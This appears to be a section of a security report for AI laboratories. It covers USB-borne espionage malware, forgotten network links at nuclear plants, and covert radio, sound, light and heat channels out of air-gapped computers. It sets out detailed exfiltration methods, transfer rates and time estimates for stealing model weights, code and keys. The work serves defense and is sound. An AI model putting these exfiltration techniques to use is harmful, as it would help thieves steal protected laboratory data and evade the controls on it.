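The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 publicly known malware frameworks built to spy on air-gapped computers. All 17 attacked Windows and carried data on USB drives. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or the Windows feature that runs a program automatically when someone plugs in a drive. Researchers have shown that air-gapped computers can also leak data by radio, sound or light, but ESET found no sign that any of the frameworks used these methods.

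In most cases, the attackers worked remotely through an infected computer with internet access. In a few, ESET saw signs of an accomplice on site who prepared the drive and collected it afterwards. About half of the frameworks could only send data out. The rest could also receive instructions, usually simple ones such as to steal files that match a pattern.

ESET found that all 17 pieces of malware it examined were for espionage, but this follows partly from its definition. It counted only malware with a hidden way to pass data from the isolated system to the attacker, which excluded programs that only did damage.

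Some of these tools went unnoticed for years. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* reports that the oldest, USBStealer, dates from 2005 but became public only in 2014. ESET's *Sednit espionage group attacking air gapped networks* (2014) attributes it to the hacking group Sednit, also known as APT28, which used it against government institutions in Eastern Europe. Antivirus companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send automatically, but isolated computers can't send them. Other frameworks may well remain undiscovered, including some that don't use USB drives.

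AI training clusters mostly run Linux, so these tools would not work on them without changes. That is only modest protection, because an attacker able to build such a framework could probably write one for Linux, and the researchers' terminals might run Windows.

### Agent.btz and the Pentagon

In 2008, a worm called agent.btz reached the US military's classified networks. Threatpost reports that it got in when someone at a base in the Middle East plugged an infected drive into a military laptop. According to CHDS, an American homeland security school, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn later said in a talk that someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he said, the Pentagon had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

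The worm was a variant of an older one that copied itself from drive to drive. "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point," Lynn told reporters, according to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010).

It is unclear whether the worm stole anything. In the article that Associated Press (2010) quotes, Lynn described a foothold "from which data could be transferred to servers under foreign control". Threatpost reported that data had been transferred, but Lynn's wording doesn't establish that. Sources also disagreed about who was responsible. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, while Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reported that people familiar with the case were skeptical. In 2016, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed the worm to one or more Russian groups.

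The Pentagon called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. It spent nearly 14 months removing the worm, according to the encyclopedia article *2008 malware infection of the United States Department of Defense*. It also temporarily banned removable storage and began using software to detect threats on individual computers sooner than planned. The episode helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

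### Fanny and Brutal Kangaroo

Fanny was a worm made by the Equation group, which researchers widely link to the US National Security Agency. The Russian security company Kaspersky described it publicly in 2015, about seven years after it began to spread. It exploited a flaw in Windows shortcuts that Stuxnet later used too. Fanny created a hidden storage area on each removable drive, which it used to carry information out of isolated computers and commands back to them. Kaspersky concluded that its main purpose was to map isolated networks, which could help an attacker prepare a later operation. There is no public account of what the attackers did with the maps.

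In 2017, WikiLeaks published CIA manuals for a set of tools called Brutal Kangaroo as part of the Vault 7 leak. The manuals describe the same route from a connected computer to a drive and then to an isolated computer. Infected computers on the isolated network could also pass tasks and data to one another, so one drive could serve several of them. ESET dates the CIA tools in the leak to 2013–2016 but has never found a copy in use, so their victims and results are unknown.

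### GoldenJackal

The espionage group GoldenJackal has built two toolsets for reaching isolated computers. ESET described both in 2024. The group used the first against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, where ESET detected it in August and September 2019 and in July 2021. It used the second against a national government organization in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024.

In the embassy attack, the malware probably disguised itself on the drive as an ordinary folder so that someone would open it on the isolated computer. It then wrote a description of that computer onto the drive. When the drive returned to a connected computer, the malware sent the description to the attackers, who could send back more programs. The next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated computer, these programs ran without anyone clicking on anything.

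ESET had to infer parts of this because it found the program that sent stolen files from the connected computer to the attackers, but not the one that copied files from the isolated computer to the drive. It therefore can't tell what the embassy lost, or whether any files left the isolated network. ESET also couldn't attribute the group to a particular country, though one term in the group's code weakly suggests Russian-speaking developers.

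Investigators often find only part of such a system. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* describes a framework that collected Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder for later exfiltration. ESET never found out how the framework's operators retrieved the files.

### Campaigns reported in 2025 and 2026

Several hacking groups still use USB drives to spread malware, but it is often unclear whether they reached an isolated network. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a North Korean group. One tool uses drives to carry commands in and stolen data out, while another replaces the owner's files with malicious shortcuts of the same names. Park doesn't name an isolated victim. In the copy he analyzed, the file meant to infect the next computer was empty, so the attackers would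 have had to fill it first.

The evidence is weaker for SnakeDisk, a USB worm that IBM found in August 2025. In *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor*, Mühr and Chung attribute it to a China-aligned group and suggest the group may want to reach isolated government systems in Thailand. The worm looks up the computer's internet address and stops if it isn't in Thailand. If the lookup fails, as it would on an isolated computer, the worm runs anyway. But it installs a program that takes commands over a network connection, which would be of little use on such a computer. Unit 42, another security research team, found that a June 2025 infection at a Southeast Asian government body probably came from a USB drive, but didn't report that the computers were isolated.

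Malware reached isolated military computers in Japan. The army received eight USB drives in March 2024 while helping after an earthquake, and six of them carried malware that American specialists had linked to Chinese hackers. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), which relays an investigation by the newspaper *Nikkei*, reports that nobody noticed the malware until February 2025, when a soldier complained of a slow computer. By then, staff had connected the drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

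*Китайські флешки зламали військові системи японської армії* (24 Канал) reports the Japanese army's claim that no secrets leaked because the malware could not send data over the internet from an isolated computer. This is not very reassuring, since espionage malware of this type carries data out on the drive. The claim would be stronger if the army had shown that the malware couldn't copy files to a drive, or that none of the drives were later plugged into a connected computer.

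The drives may not have been infected deliberately. They were cheap counterfeits that reported a capacity of one terabyte but held no more than 240 gigabytes, and investigators couldn't establish where anyone had bought them. Some security specialists think the infection could have come from careless practices at a factory.

### How much a drive can carry

The documents spies usually want are small. At one megabyte each, 2,000 Word or PDF files fit into two gigabytes. The 250,000 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks obtained in 2010 came to about 1.6 gigabytes of text.

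A frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more, which malware would struggle to hide on somebody else's drive. One of the North Korean group's tools infects a drive only if at least two gigabytes are free. At two gigabytes per trip, malware would need 500 trips to carry out a one-terabyte model. The table also shows the number of trips for weights compressed to one bit each, or about 63 gigabytes.

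| Hidden space used per trip | Original weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 gigabytes | 500 trips | 32 trips |
| 20 gigabytes | 50 trips | 4 trips |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 trips | 1 trip |
| 1 terabyte | 1 trip | 1 trip |

At one trip a week, the slowest case would take almost ten years for the original weights but about seven months for the compressed ones. A drive that writes 100 megabytes a second also takes more than three minutes to copy 20 gigabytes and nearly three hours to copy a terabyte, so an employee who plugs it in briefly to move a few files would unplug it before a large theft was complete.

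An accomplice inside the laboratory doesn't face these limits. Someone who can leave a large disk connected to the right machine for an afternoon can take the full weights in one trip. A 20-terabyte disk would hold 20 copies of the model. Preventing theft on physical media therefore depends on how well the laboratory controls its disks and the people who handle them.

Malware on a researcher's terminal would probably not reach the weights if the laboratory kept them in an enclave like the one in the SL5 design. The malware could still reach the training code and the notes on failed experiments. A million lines of code take up about 40 megabytes, which would fit unnoticed on almost any drive. The espionage tools found so far are therefore much better suited to stealing a laboratory's methods than its models.

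### Bans and port removal

The simplest defense is to ban removable media, but the Pentagon's experience shows that a ban is hard to maintain because people still need to move files. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, which reposts an October 2026 article from *The Register*, includes the recollections of a man named Henkel. He said US Air Force pilots planned missions partly on unclassified computers and partly on classified ones, and moved data between them on CDs and later on thumb drives. In Afghanistan, staff bought the drives from local shops because that was easier than bringing in American equipment, and Henkel said enemies began supplying infected ones. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the account of how agent.btz crossed the air gap.

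The Pentagon later lifted part of its ban after introducing other controls. The *Washington Post*, quoted in emptywheel (2011), noted that these controls didn't stop the leak to WikiLeaks. The government accused an Army intelligence analyst who already had access to the classified network and so would not have needed malware.

ESET calls removing or disabling USB ports on every isolated computer "the ultimate protection", but recognizes that some organizations can't go that far. A laboratory could leave working ports only in the staging area and remove them from researchers' terminals, since the internal network can deliver everything researchers need. Staff would then have to guard a few machines instead of thousands.

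### Scanning and blocking programs

Japan's army required staff to scan outside drives when they received them and again during use, yet the malware went undetected for almost a year. An official admitted anonymously that many controls had failed and that the army didn't know why the virus checks had missed it. Security companies had already seen the same malware in attacks in Vietnam and Australia, so newness alone can't explain the failure.

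A scanning station is more useful if outside drives go no further than the station. Staff can copy the files they need onto one of the laboratory's own drives, which keeps counterfeit hardware and hidden programs away from the isolated network, although an infected document could still get through.

Computers inside the air gap can also be set to block programs from running directly from a drive. Together with turning off automatic start, this would disrupt many of the methods in ESET's comparison. The computers also need prompt patching, because Microsoft has fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files in as many years, and some of these let a drive infect a computer without the user clicking anything. Patches for flaws that an incoming drive can exploit are therefore another exception to the practice of waiting several weeks before installing them.

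### Stopping the return trip

A laboratory can do more against espionage by not letting drives back out. It can bring data in through a one-way diode or keep every incoming disk inside permanently, so that no drive can carry stolen files out. Keeping the disks costs little for small transfers. For large ones, the laboratory could use the disks as storage inside, or wipe and destroy them.

Results still have to get out, so the laboratory would need a separate export station where staff write approved files to new media. Malware could try to hide stolen data inside those files, but it would have much less room than on a whole drive. This arrangement looks stronger than scanning because it doesn't depend on recognizing the malware. However, there is little public evidence of how well it works, since organizations seldom report failed attacks.

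Logs help investigators and may deter insiders. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, also recommends software that detects or blocks attempts to copy sensitive data to USB devices. Such software should detect someone copying a terabyte of weights, but it would be less likely to detect 40 megabytes of code hidden among approved charts, especially if malware controlled the computer that keeps the log.

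None of these controls is enough against the person who runs the export station. India's air force chief told a conference in November 2026 that his force's networks were safe from outside cyberattack because they were air-gapped, and that adversaries were therefore turning to insiders. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* adds that in some American secure rooms, staff need advance permission even to copy files to an approved disc. A laboratory could require two people for each export and have a third compare the finished disk with the approved list. When it ships weights between sites, it can send the decryption keys separately, so a courier who steals the disks can't use them.

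## Forgotten and undeclared connections in industrial and nuclear plants

Over the years, staff and suppliers at power stations and factories add cables, modems and radio links to the computers that run the machinery, and the plant's records omit some of them. Operators often still describe these computers as isolated. An unrecorded link is more convenient for an attacker than an infected drive because the attacker can use it at any hour and doesn't need someone to carry anything into the plant.

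### How an isolated network gains connections

Most of these links have an ordinary business purpose. Head office wants live figures from the plant, the regulator wants quick diagnostics when something breaks, and suppliers want to monitor and update their equipment from their own offices. *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, 2015), a study for the British think tank Chatham House, found that nuclear plants increasingly send this data over the internet because carrying it out on USB drives is slow. One of the 30 specialists interviewed for the study recalled that 25 or 30 years earlier "we did everything via phone".

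Plants commonly connect one computer to both the machinery network and the office network, so that it can collect readings from the machinery and pass them to the office. An intruder who takes over this computer from the office network may be able to send commands to the machinery. Some plants prevent this with a data diode, which lets readings out and nothing in. Others set up a firewall to do the same, but an intruder can change a firewall's settings.

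Some connections are supposed to be temporary, but a contractor who adds a router for one job may forget to remove it. Contractors may also set up Wi-Fi in the site office for convenience, although nuclear plants generally forbid wireless equipment. A technician may add a connection by replacing a worn part with one that has the same serial number, without knowing that the manufacturer has since added Wi-Fi. Baylon and colleagues found that, for these reasons, plants' network diagrams are frequently wrong.

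Engineers also bring their own laptops and plug them into controllers to run tests. One interviewee, a veteran of US plants, had seen people start up such laptops in the control room and sign in to their email. The interviewee said that nobody checks whether a laptop belongs to the plant, even though plants send two people to set a valve and a third to check it.

### How common the links are

The best-known figures come from Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations center. He told a US House hearing in May 2011 that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found a control network separated from the company's business network. The two networks had 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

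Companies volunteered for the assessments, and some may have asked for help because they already had a problem, so the average of 11 may be too high for industry as a whole. It is harder to attribute the absence of a single isolated network in hundreds of assessments to this selection, at least for ordinary companies. But an outside attacker still has to break into the business network before using its connection to the plant, which makes that connection less exposed than a direct one to the internet.

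Eric Byres, a control engineer who had founded an industrial firewall company, used McGurk's figures in a 2013 column for Communications of the ACM. He called the air gap a myth and argued that a modern plant can't do without outside data, including corrected control programs from consultants, new recipes from the laboratory, software patches and antivirus updates. If the company unplugs the network cable, engineers bring these in on USB drives and laptops or through a modem, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. He noted that Siemens had once advised customers to use an air gap but later dropped the advice.

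Byres combined two separate claims. The first is that most plants described as isolated are not, and McGurk's figures support it. The second is that real isolation doesn't work because people carry files across it. A network that takes in files only by hand is still air-gapped under the strict definition, but its security depends on how well staff check those files. Byres also allowed an exception for very dangerous systems and believed that reactor controls were air-gapped. Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), a reply to an earlier article by Byres, agreed that true air gaps survive in the most sensitive control systems and recommended one-way gateways elsewhere. Its author worked for a company that sells those gateways.

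Other researchers count control systems that are visible from the public internet. In 2024, the scanning company Censys found about 145,000 industrial control services worldwide. One of the people Baylon and colleagues interviewed had used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find French nuclear plants with internet connections. These searches miss every link that runs through a business network or a private line, so they can't show that a plant is isolated. They are also a poor measure of danger, because a visible device may control only the heating in an office.

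### Davis-Besse and the consultant's line

On January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer infected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Plant staff believed a firewall protected their network, according to SecurityFocus (2003). The firewall did block the type of traffic Slammer used to spread. But a consultant had a leased line that joined the owner's corporate network behind the firewall, according to a notice from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2003). The worm spread along this line from the consultant's company to the corporate network, and then to the plant's network. Baylon and colleagues also give a version in which the worm came from an engineer's home laptop, but the regulator's account is more detailed and was written within months of the event.

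The infected machines produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate. Operators lost a display of the reactor's main safety readings for nearly five hours and another monitoring computer for just over six. The plant's control and protection functions kept working, and the safety display had an analog backup.

The NRC said in a press release (2003) that neither failed system affected safe operation, and that its rules require safety systems to be isolated or able only to send data. The evidence supports the claim of separation, because although Slammer could infect only computers with a particular Microsoft database program, its traffic would probably have disrupted other equipment on the same network.

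Representative Edward Markey challenged the safety claim in a letter to the regulator's chairman (Markey, 2003). He suggested that the display existed because monitoring equipment had failed in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. CBS News reported that operators use both systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither formally counts as safety equipment. Nobody needed the display that day because the reactor had been shut down for almost a year and held no fuel. In an emergency at a working reactor, the staff would have had to rely on the backup.

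Eleven months earlier, the regulator had warned plants about lines that bypass a firewall. The company's IT staff handled the warning but didn't tell the engineers who looked after the plant's computers. Those engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a patch six months before the worm appeared. Afterwards, the company put a firewall between the plant and the corporate network and required staff to document every external connection.

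### Gundremmingen and Kudankulam

RWE, the operator of the German nuclear plant Gundremmingen, found malware on an isolated system there. Reuters' *German nuclear plant infected with computer viruses, operator says* (2016) reports that the system had been fitted in 2008 with software for visualizing data from the equipment that moves nuclear fuel. eWeek's *German Nuclear Plant Is 'Riddled' With Malware* adds that malware was found on 18 removable drives used with office computers.

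In its defense, RWE said the two main viruses, Conficker and Ramnit, couldn't activate, update themselves or steal data because the system had no internet connection, according to BBC's *German nuclear plant hit by computer viruses*. This is believable for common criminal malware, which depends on outside servers, but it would not be true of malware like Stuxnet, which carried its instructions with it.

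Conficker dates from 2008 and Ramnit from 2010, so any up-to-date virus scanner should have recognized both by 2016. Either nobody had scanned the system properly or the infection was old. *Bericht über die IT-Sicherheit im AKW Gundremmingen*, a motion by Bause, Hartmann and other opposition members of the Bavarian parliament, called on the state government to report how many machines were infected and since when. RWE's isolation of the system seems to have limited the harm, but it may also have made staff less careful about looking for malware.

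Malware was found on the administrative network at Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear plant. India's computer emergency team reported it to the plant's operator on September 4, 2019. At the end of October, a Twitter user claimed that attackers might have taken over a domain controller, a server that controls who can log in across a network. Scroll.in's *There was malware in computer at Kudankulam plant, confirms Nuclear Power Corporation* reports that the plant denied that a cyberattack was possible. The operator admitted the next day that there had been malware.

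The operator said that the infected computer belonged to a user on the internet-connected administrative network, which was isolated from the critical network. Rediff (2019) quotes the operator as saying that investigators had found the plant systems unaffected. A few days later, according to Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019), the plant described its critical systems as "air-gapped and impossible to hack".

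No public evidence contradicts the claim that the reactors were unaffected, but the claim rests on an investigation by the government department that owns the operator. The plant's earlier denial, made eight weeks after the warning, is a reason for caution. If the attackers did control a domain controller, they could have reached far more than one person's computer. An administrative network can also hold equipment lists, drawings and contractors' names, which would help someone plan an attack on the isolated systems.

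### When separate systems still affect each other

The malware in these three cases is not known to have interfered with reactor controls, but an incident at the Hatch plant in Georgia shows that a safety system can depend on a less protected network. In March 2008, an engineer updated a computer on Hatch's business network and restarted it. The update synchronized data with a control system and briefly reset that system's readings to zero. The safety system treated the zeros as a shortage of cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours, according to Baylon and colleagues.

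The safety system worked correctly, since an unnecessary shutdown is much better than a missed one. But a routine change in an office had stopped a reactor without malware or any attempt to get through a barrier. A false reading that looked normal could be more dangerous than a reading of zero. One interviewee also told Baylon and colleagues that plants used to keep emergency shutdown equipment completely separate, but that manufacturers now often combine control and safety functions in one device because it is cheaper.

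### Equivalent links in an AI data center

An AI laboratory could disconnect its training cluster and still have outside connections through the equipment that keeps the building running. Each server also normally contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff remotely restart the server, reinstall its software or update its firmware, even when the server is switched off. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight to a server, would have 12,500 of these controllers. If technicians plugged one in a thousand into the wrong network, there would be about 12 undeclared connections.

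An intruder who controls this equipment can operate at a level below the software that researchers rely on for security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that a compromise of management systems can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends isolating the management network and giving it the highest level of protection. Guo and Tomlinson also list these controllers among the threats to AI data centers.

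The table lists the connections an operator would probably find, and ways to do without them behind a full air gap.

| System | Usual outside connection | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power controls | The supplier or a distant control room monitors and adjusts the equipment | A control room on site, with trained staff day and night |
| Server management controllers | Administrators restart and repair servers remotely | A management network entirely inside the air gap |
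| Vendor telemetry | Storage, switches and power supplies send fault reports to their makers | Local logs, with selected reports carried out by hand |
| Clocks | Servers get the time from the internet | A satellite receiver on the roof or an atomic clock |
| Licences | Software checks with its maker that the customer has paid | Long-term licences or codes exchanged by hand |
| Cameras and badge readers | A security company or cloud service stores video and manages access | Recorders and an access database on site |
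| Fire alarms | The alarm panel calls the fire service or a monitoring company | A separate panel that receives only a simple alarm signal |

Some of these replacements create smaller problems. A satellite receiver picks up radio signals, so someone nearby could send it a false time signal, which might put the logs out of order or make valid security certificates appear to have expired. An atomic clock avoids this but slowly drifts. A camera on an isolated network can still record a researcher's screen, so the laboratory has to protect the recordings as carefully as the screen.

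Cooling is harder to separate because the cluster depends on it physically. An attacker who can reach only the pumps can't read the weights, but can overheat the chips or force a shutdown. The laboratory might then lose days of training and still truthfully announce, as the nuclear operators did, that nobody had entered its training network.

A laboratory also can't simply copy the nuclear industry's use of outward data diodes. Nuclear operators mainly worry about sabotage, so a link that only sends readings out is fairly safe for them. A laboratory must also guard against theft, and an outward link gives stolen data a way out. If 1,000 cooling sensors each sent four bytes every ten seconds, the link would carry about 1.4 megabytes an hour. Malware that could insert data from the cluster into that stream and use all of its capacity would take a little over a day to send out a million lines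 of training code, and five years to send even a compressed copy of a one-terabyte model. The laboratory could reduce the risk further by sending out only an hourly summary, or nothing.

### Finding the links and testing them again

The inventory should start outside the computers, for example with a list of every contract that includes remote support and every communications line that a carrier bills to the site. This list would miss any line that a supplier pays for, which may have been true of the consultant's line at Davis-Besse. Someone therefore has to follow each cable from where it enters the building to the equipment at the other end. A radio survey can find Wi-Fi and mobile modems, but it has to run continuously, because a modem that connects to its manufacturer once a month transmits nothing the rest of the time.

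Next, staff record which devices communicate on each network and compare the result with the list of approved connections. Listening to existing traffic is safer than sending test messages to every device, because some industrial controllers fail under heavy traffic. In 2006, the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had to shut down a reactor after its recirculation pumps failed. Nobody had attacked the plant, and the cause appears to have been excess traffic on its own network. A careless security scan of a data center's cooling system might cause a similar failure.

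The laboratory can then test the isolation directly. It could put a small program on every internal network. Each hour, the program would try to contact the laboratory's own outside server, using web requests, name lookups and any other available route. If a message arrives, the server alerts the security team. This would catch mistakes like the name lookup error behind OpenAI's September incident, if the program tried the same route. It wouldn't find a modem attached to a single machine, so the cable and radio checks are still necessary.

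Leverett (2019) stresses in *Cyber Insurance for Civil Nuclear Facilities*, another study for Chatham House, that industrial air gaps need continual maintenance. To see how much the frequency of checks matters, suppose contractors and staff create one undeclared link a month. If the laboratory finds and removes them all in a yearly audit, each link stays open for six months on average, and about six are open at any time. If it checks every week instead, each link lasts three or four days on average, and the network has an undeclared link for about 42 days a year.

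Creating fewer links is better still. Each approved connection could have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which a technician unplugs it unless the owner justifies it again. Staff could check whether replacement parts contain radios before installing them, and allow only the laboratory's own laptops near the equipment. The people who run the cooling and the servers need to see the same list as the security team, or a warning may reach only one department, as it did at Davis-Besse.

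Staff will be more tempted to break these rules during an emergency than during ordinary maintenance. Suppose a cooling fault stops a cluster that costs $200,000 an hour to leave idle. If the manufacturer can fix the fault remotely in 20 minutes but its nearest technician is six hours away, plugging in a modem would save about $1.1 million. RAND's ban on connecting outside devices for urgent repairs would be easier to follow if the laboratory had spare equipment and a trained repair crew on site.

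## Signals that leave isolated computers, and how much they can carry

A computer with no network cable, modem or USB port still gives off radio waves, magnetic fields, sound, light and heat. Someone nearby can sometimes work out from these signals what the computer is doing, and malware can vary them on purpose to send data across the air gap. Researchers have demonstrated many of these covert channels. Most are so slow that sending out a frontier model's weights would take centuries, but sending an encryption key could take less than a second.

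### Passive leaks and deliberate signals

The oldest form of the problem is passive leakage, which needs no malware. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) recounts how the US National Security Agency and its allies discovered that old tube monitors gave off radio waves that revealed the picture on the screen. In 1985, Wim van Eck showed publicly that an eavesdropper outside the building could rebuild the picture from these waves. The TEMPEST rules deal with this leakage.

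Information can leak through sound and light as well as radio. In 2013, researchers recovered encryption keys from the faint sounds a computer made while calculating. In 2020, others aimed a telescope at a hanging light bulb hundreds of meters away and reconstructed a conversation in the room from tiny changes in the bulb's brightness. Someone could use that method to overhear researchers discussing a training technique, which is one reason the SL5 draft bans most windows.

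A passive eavesdropper can collect only what the equipment happens to leak, such as a page on a researcher's screen. Malware can choose the most valuable file and send it repeatedly until the receiver has all of it, but the attacker first has to get the malware onto the isolated network and then put a receiver nearby. *BitWhisper* (2015) points out that most of these channels carry data only outward, so the attacker can't use them to send new instructions to the malware.

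### How each kind of signal works

Much of the research comes from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The group looks for computer parts that software can make louder, brighter, hotter or more electrically active.

A wire gives off radio waves when its current changes quickly. The wires between a processor and its memory do this constantly, so malware can signal by alternating heavy memory use with pauses. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) tested this on three desktop computers. A receiver three meters away picked up 1,000 bits per second, with 2 to 4 percent of the bits wrong. At 100 bits per second, it received everything correctly from seven meters. Above 5,000 bits per second, errors were usually too frequent for the method to work well.

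Currents inside a processor also create magnetic fields. Slowly changing fields can pass through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, but slow changes carry little data. MIRI reports that *ODINI* (2018) sent 40 bits per second out of such a cage.

The simplest source of sound signals is a loudspeaker playing tones too high for people to hear. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) used a smartwatch on the user's wrist to receive them. Computers without speakers can still send signals by sound, because coils and capacitors in other parts vibrate as their current changes. *PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024) made computer screens emit sound by displaying patterns of black and white stripes, and *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) produced sound from power supplies. An earlier experiment, listed in *LED-it-GO* (2017), used cooling fans to send 900 bits an hour.

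Malware can also send data by blinking an indicator light, which a camera can read from tens or even hundreds of meters away, according to *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024). Unlike the outward-only channels, security cameras with infrared lamps can carry data in both directions.

Heat is the slowest medium. One computer sends data by warming up, and the temperature sensor in a computer beside it registers the change. Malware can also send data through a power cable by varying how much power the processor draws. Someone with access to the cable reads the signal by measuring the current.

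| Signal | Reported rate | Range | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory | 1,000 bits per second; 100 bits per second | 3 meters; 7 meters | Three desktop computers, radio receiver | Guri, *RAMBO* |
| Radio from memory (BitJabber, 2020) | 300,000 bits per second; 100,000 bits per second | Next to the computer; through 15 centimeters of concrete | Ordinary memory chips | MIRI |
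| Magnetic field from the processor | 40 bits per second | 1.5 meters | Through a Faraday cage | MIRI |
| Ultrasound from speakers | 5 to 50 bits per second | More than 6 meters | Received by a smartwatch | Guri, *SmartAttack* |
| Sound from a screen | 5 to 20 bits per second | 2 to 2.5 meters | Four screens, nearby phone or laptop | Guri, *PIXHELL Attack* |
| Sound from a power supply | 40 bits per second; 5 bits per second | 1 meter; 6 meters | One of the tested computers reached 6 meters | *POWER-SUPPLaY* |
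| Disk drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | Unobstructed view of the light | *LED-it-GO* |
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | 40 centimeters | Two adjacent computers | *LED-it-GO* |
| Current in a power cable | 1,000 bits per second | Not stated | Software changes the processor's load | MIRI |

Researchers achieved these rates when they set up both ends of the channel themselves. Some of the rates also rest on little data. In the smartwatch experiment, one signal from a laptop failed completely at eight meters but arrived perfectly at nine. Nearly all the error rates are multiples of 1/24, which suggests each came from a single message of about 24 bits.

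### What fits through

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 254 years to send, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. The table compares three speeds. The slowest is the top rate for the screen, and the fastest is BitJabber's rate through concrete.

| Stolen material | 20 bits per second | 1,000 bits per second | 100,000 bits per second |
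|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 13 seconds | A quarter of a second | Almost instant |
| Ten pages describing a method | 3.3 hours | 4 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| A million lines of code (40 megabytes) | 6 months | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |
| Weights compressed to one bit each | 790 years | 16 years | 58 days |
| Original weights (one terabyte) | 12,700 years | 254 years | 2.5 years |

At the speeds most researchers report, a single channel is a far greater threat to keys, passwords and short descriptions of methods than to weights. Even a million lines of code might get out during one training run. A model's architecture might also leak this way, because RAND observes that it contains far less information than the weights, and a few pages could describe it.

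BitJabber is a serious exception because, at its top speed of 300,000 bits per second, it could send compressed weights in only 19 days. The receiver would have to stay right beside the computer throughout, and the malware would need almost uninterrupted control of the memory. Still, weights are safe from these channels only if something limits the faster ones. According to MIRI, BitJabber's range was about three meters with a standard metal computer case and more than eight meters with a glass one.

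### Many machines in a noisy hall

An attacker who controls many computers could have each one send a different part of the model. Guri recorded four screens signalling at once and calculated that the total data rate grows with the number of screens if each uses its own frequencies.

Suppose each of the 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 chips sent 1,000 bits per second. Together they would send 12.5 million bits per second, enough to transmit the original weights in about a week and the compressed weights in 11 hours. But a receiver with a range of three meters can't pick up every server in a hall. If it could pick up 100 of them, it would receive 100,000 bits per second, and the compressed weights would take 58 days.

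Even that estimate is too high, because identical servers run their memory at the same speed, so their signals would overlap and the receiver would struggle to separate them. To pick up signals from the whole cluster, an attacker would need more than 100 receivers spread around the hall and a way to get the recordings out, and someone with that much access could probably steal a disk instead.

Noise also reduces the rate. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most data that any channel can carry:

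C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, S is the strength of the signal at the receiver and N is the strength of the noise. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, ten times as much noise cuts the maximum rate to about a tenth.

A data center running a large training job has thousands of fans and constant heavy use of memory, which could interfere with these signals. Guri warns that a heavy workload elsewhere on the same computer can disrupt the memory signal, although in his tests the signal worked from inside a virtual machine. None of the experiments described here took place in a working AI data center, so it is unknown how much noise would slow transmission there. If noise cut a channel from 1,000 bits per second to 10, sending the original weights would take 25,000 years, but sending a key would still take only 26 seconds.

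The kind of background noise also affects reception. Typing barely affected the smartwatch's reception, because most keyboard sound is at lower frequencies than the signal. Fans might drown out the faint sound from a screen without affecting radio signals. Servers usually have no screens or speakers, so channels that use them mainly threaten the researchers' terminals.

### Hardware built to send data

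The low rates apply to ordinary computers running malicious software. Hidden hardware can send data much faster. MIRI cites purpose-built ultrasonic devices that sent 180,000 bits per second through six meters of air, and others that sent 17 million bits per second through about six centimeters of steel. At the second rate, sending the original weights would take a little over five days.

Signals could also leave through the cooling system, because water-filled pipes carry sound well and the water itself can conduct an electrical signal. An attacker could in principle hide a transmitter in a server and a receiver farther along the pipe. MIRI suggests breaking the path by letting the water fall through open air into a tank.

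To use such a device, an attacker has to corrupt a supplier or get an insider to install it. MIRI's survey covers a harder case, in which the data center's owner hides the equipment to cheat on an international AI agreement. A laboratory protecting its own weights can open any of its servers, though an ordinary inspection could miss a device buried inside a chip or circuit board.

### Whether spies use these channels

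No publicly confirmed espionage case has relied on malware that sent data across an air gap by radio, sound, light or heat. All 17 espionage frameworks in ESET's comparison used USB drives. The leaks that Guri lists as real cases involved infected drives or people who already had access, such as Edward Snowden.

Spies have planted hardware that exploits the same physics. In 1984, American investigators found Soviet bugs in 16 IBM typewriters from US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad. The bugs used magnetic sensors to detect which keys people pressed, and sent the results by radio. Unlike Guri's, this attack required someone to alter the machines.

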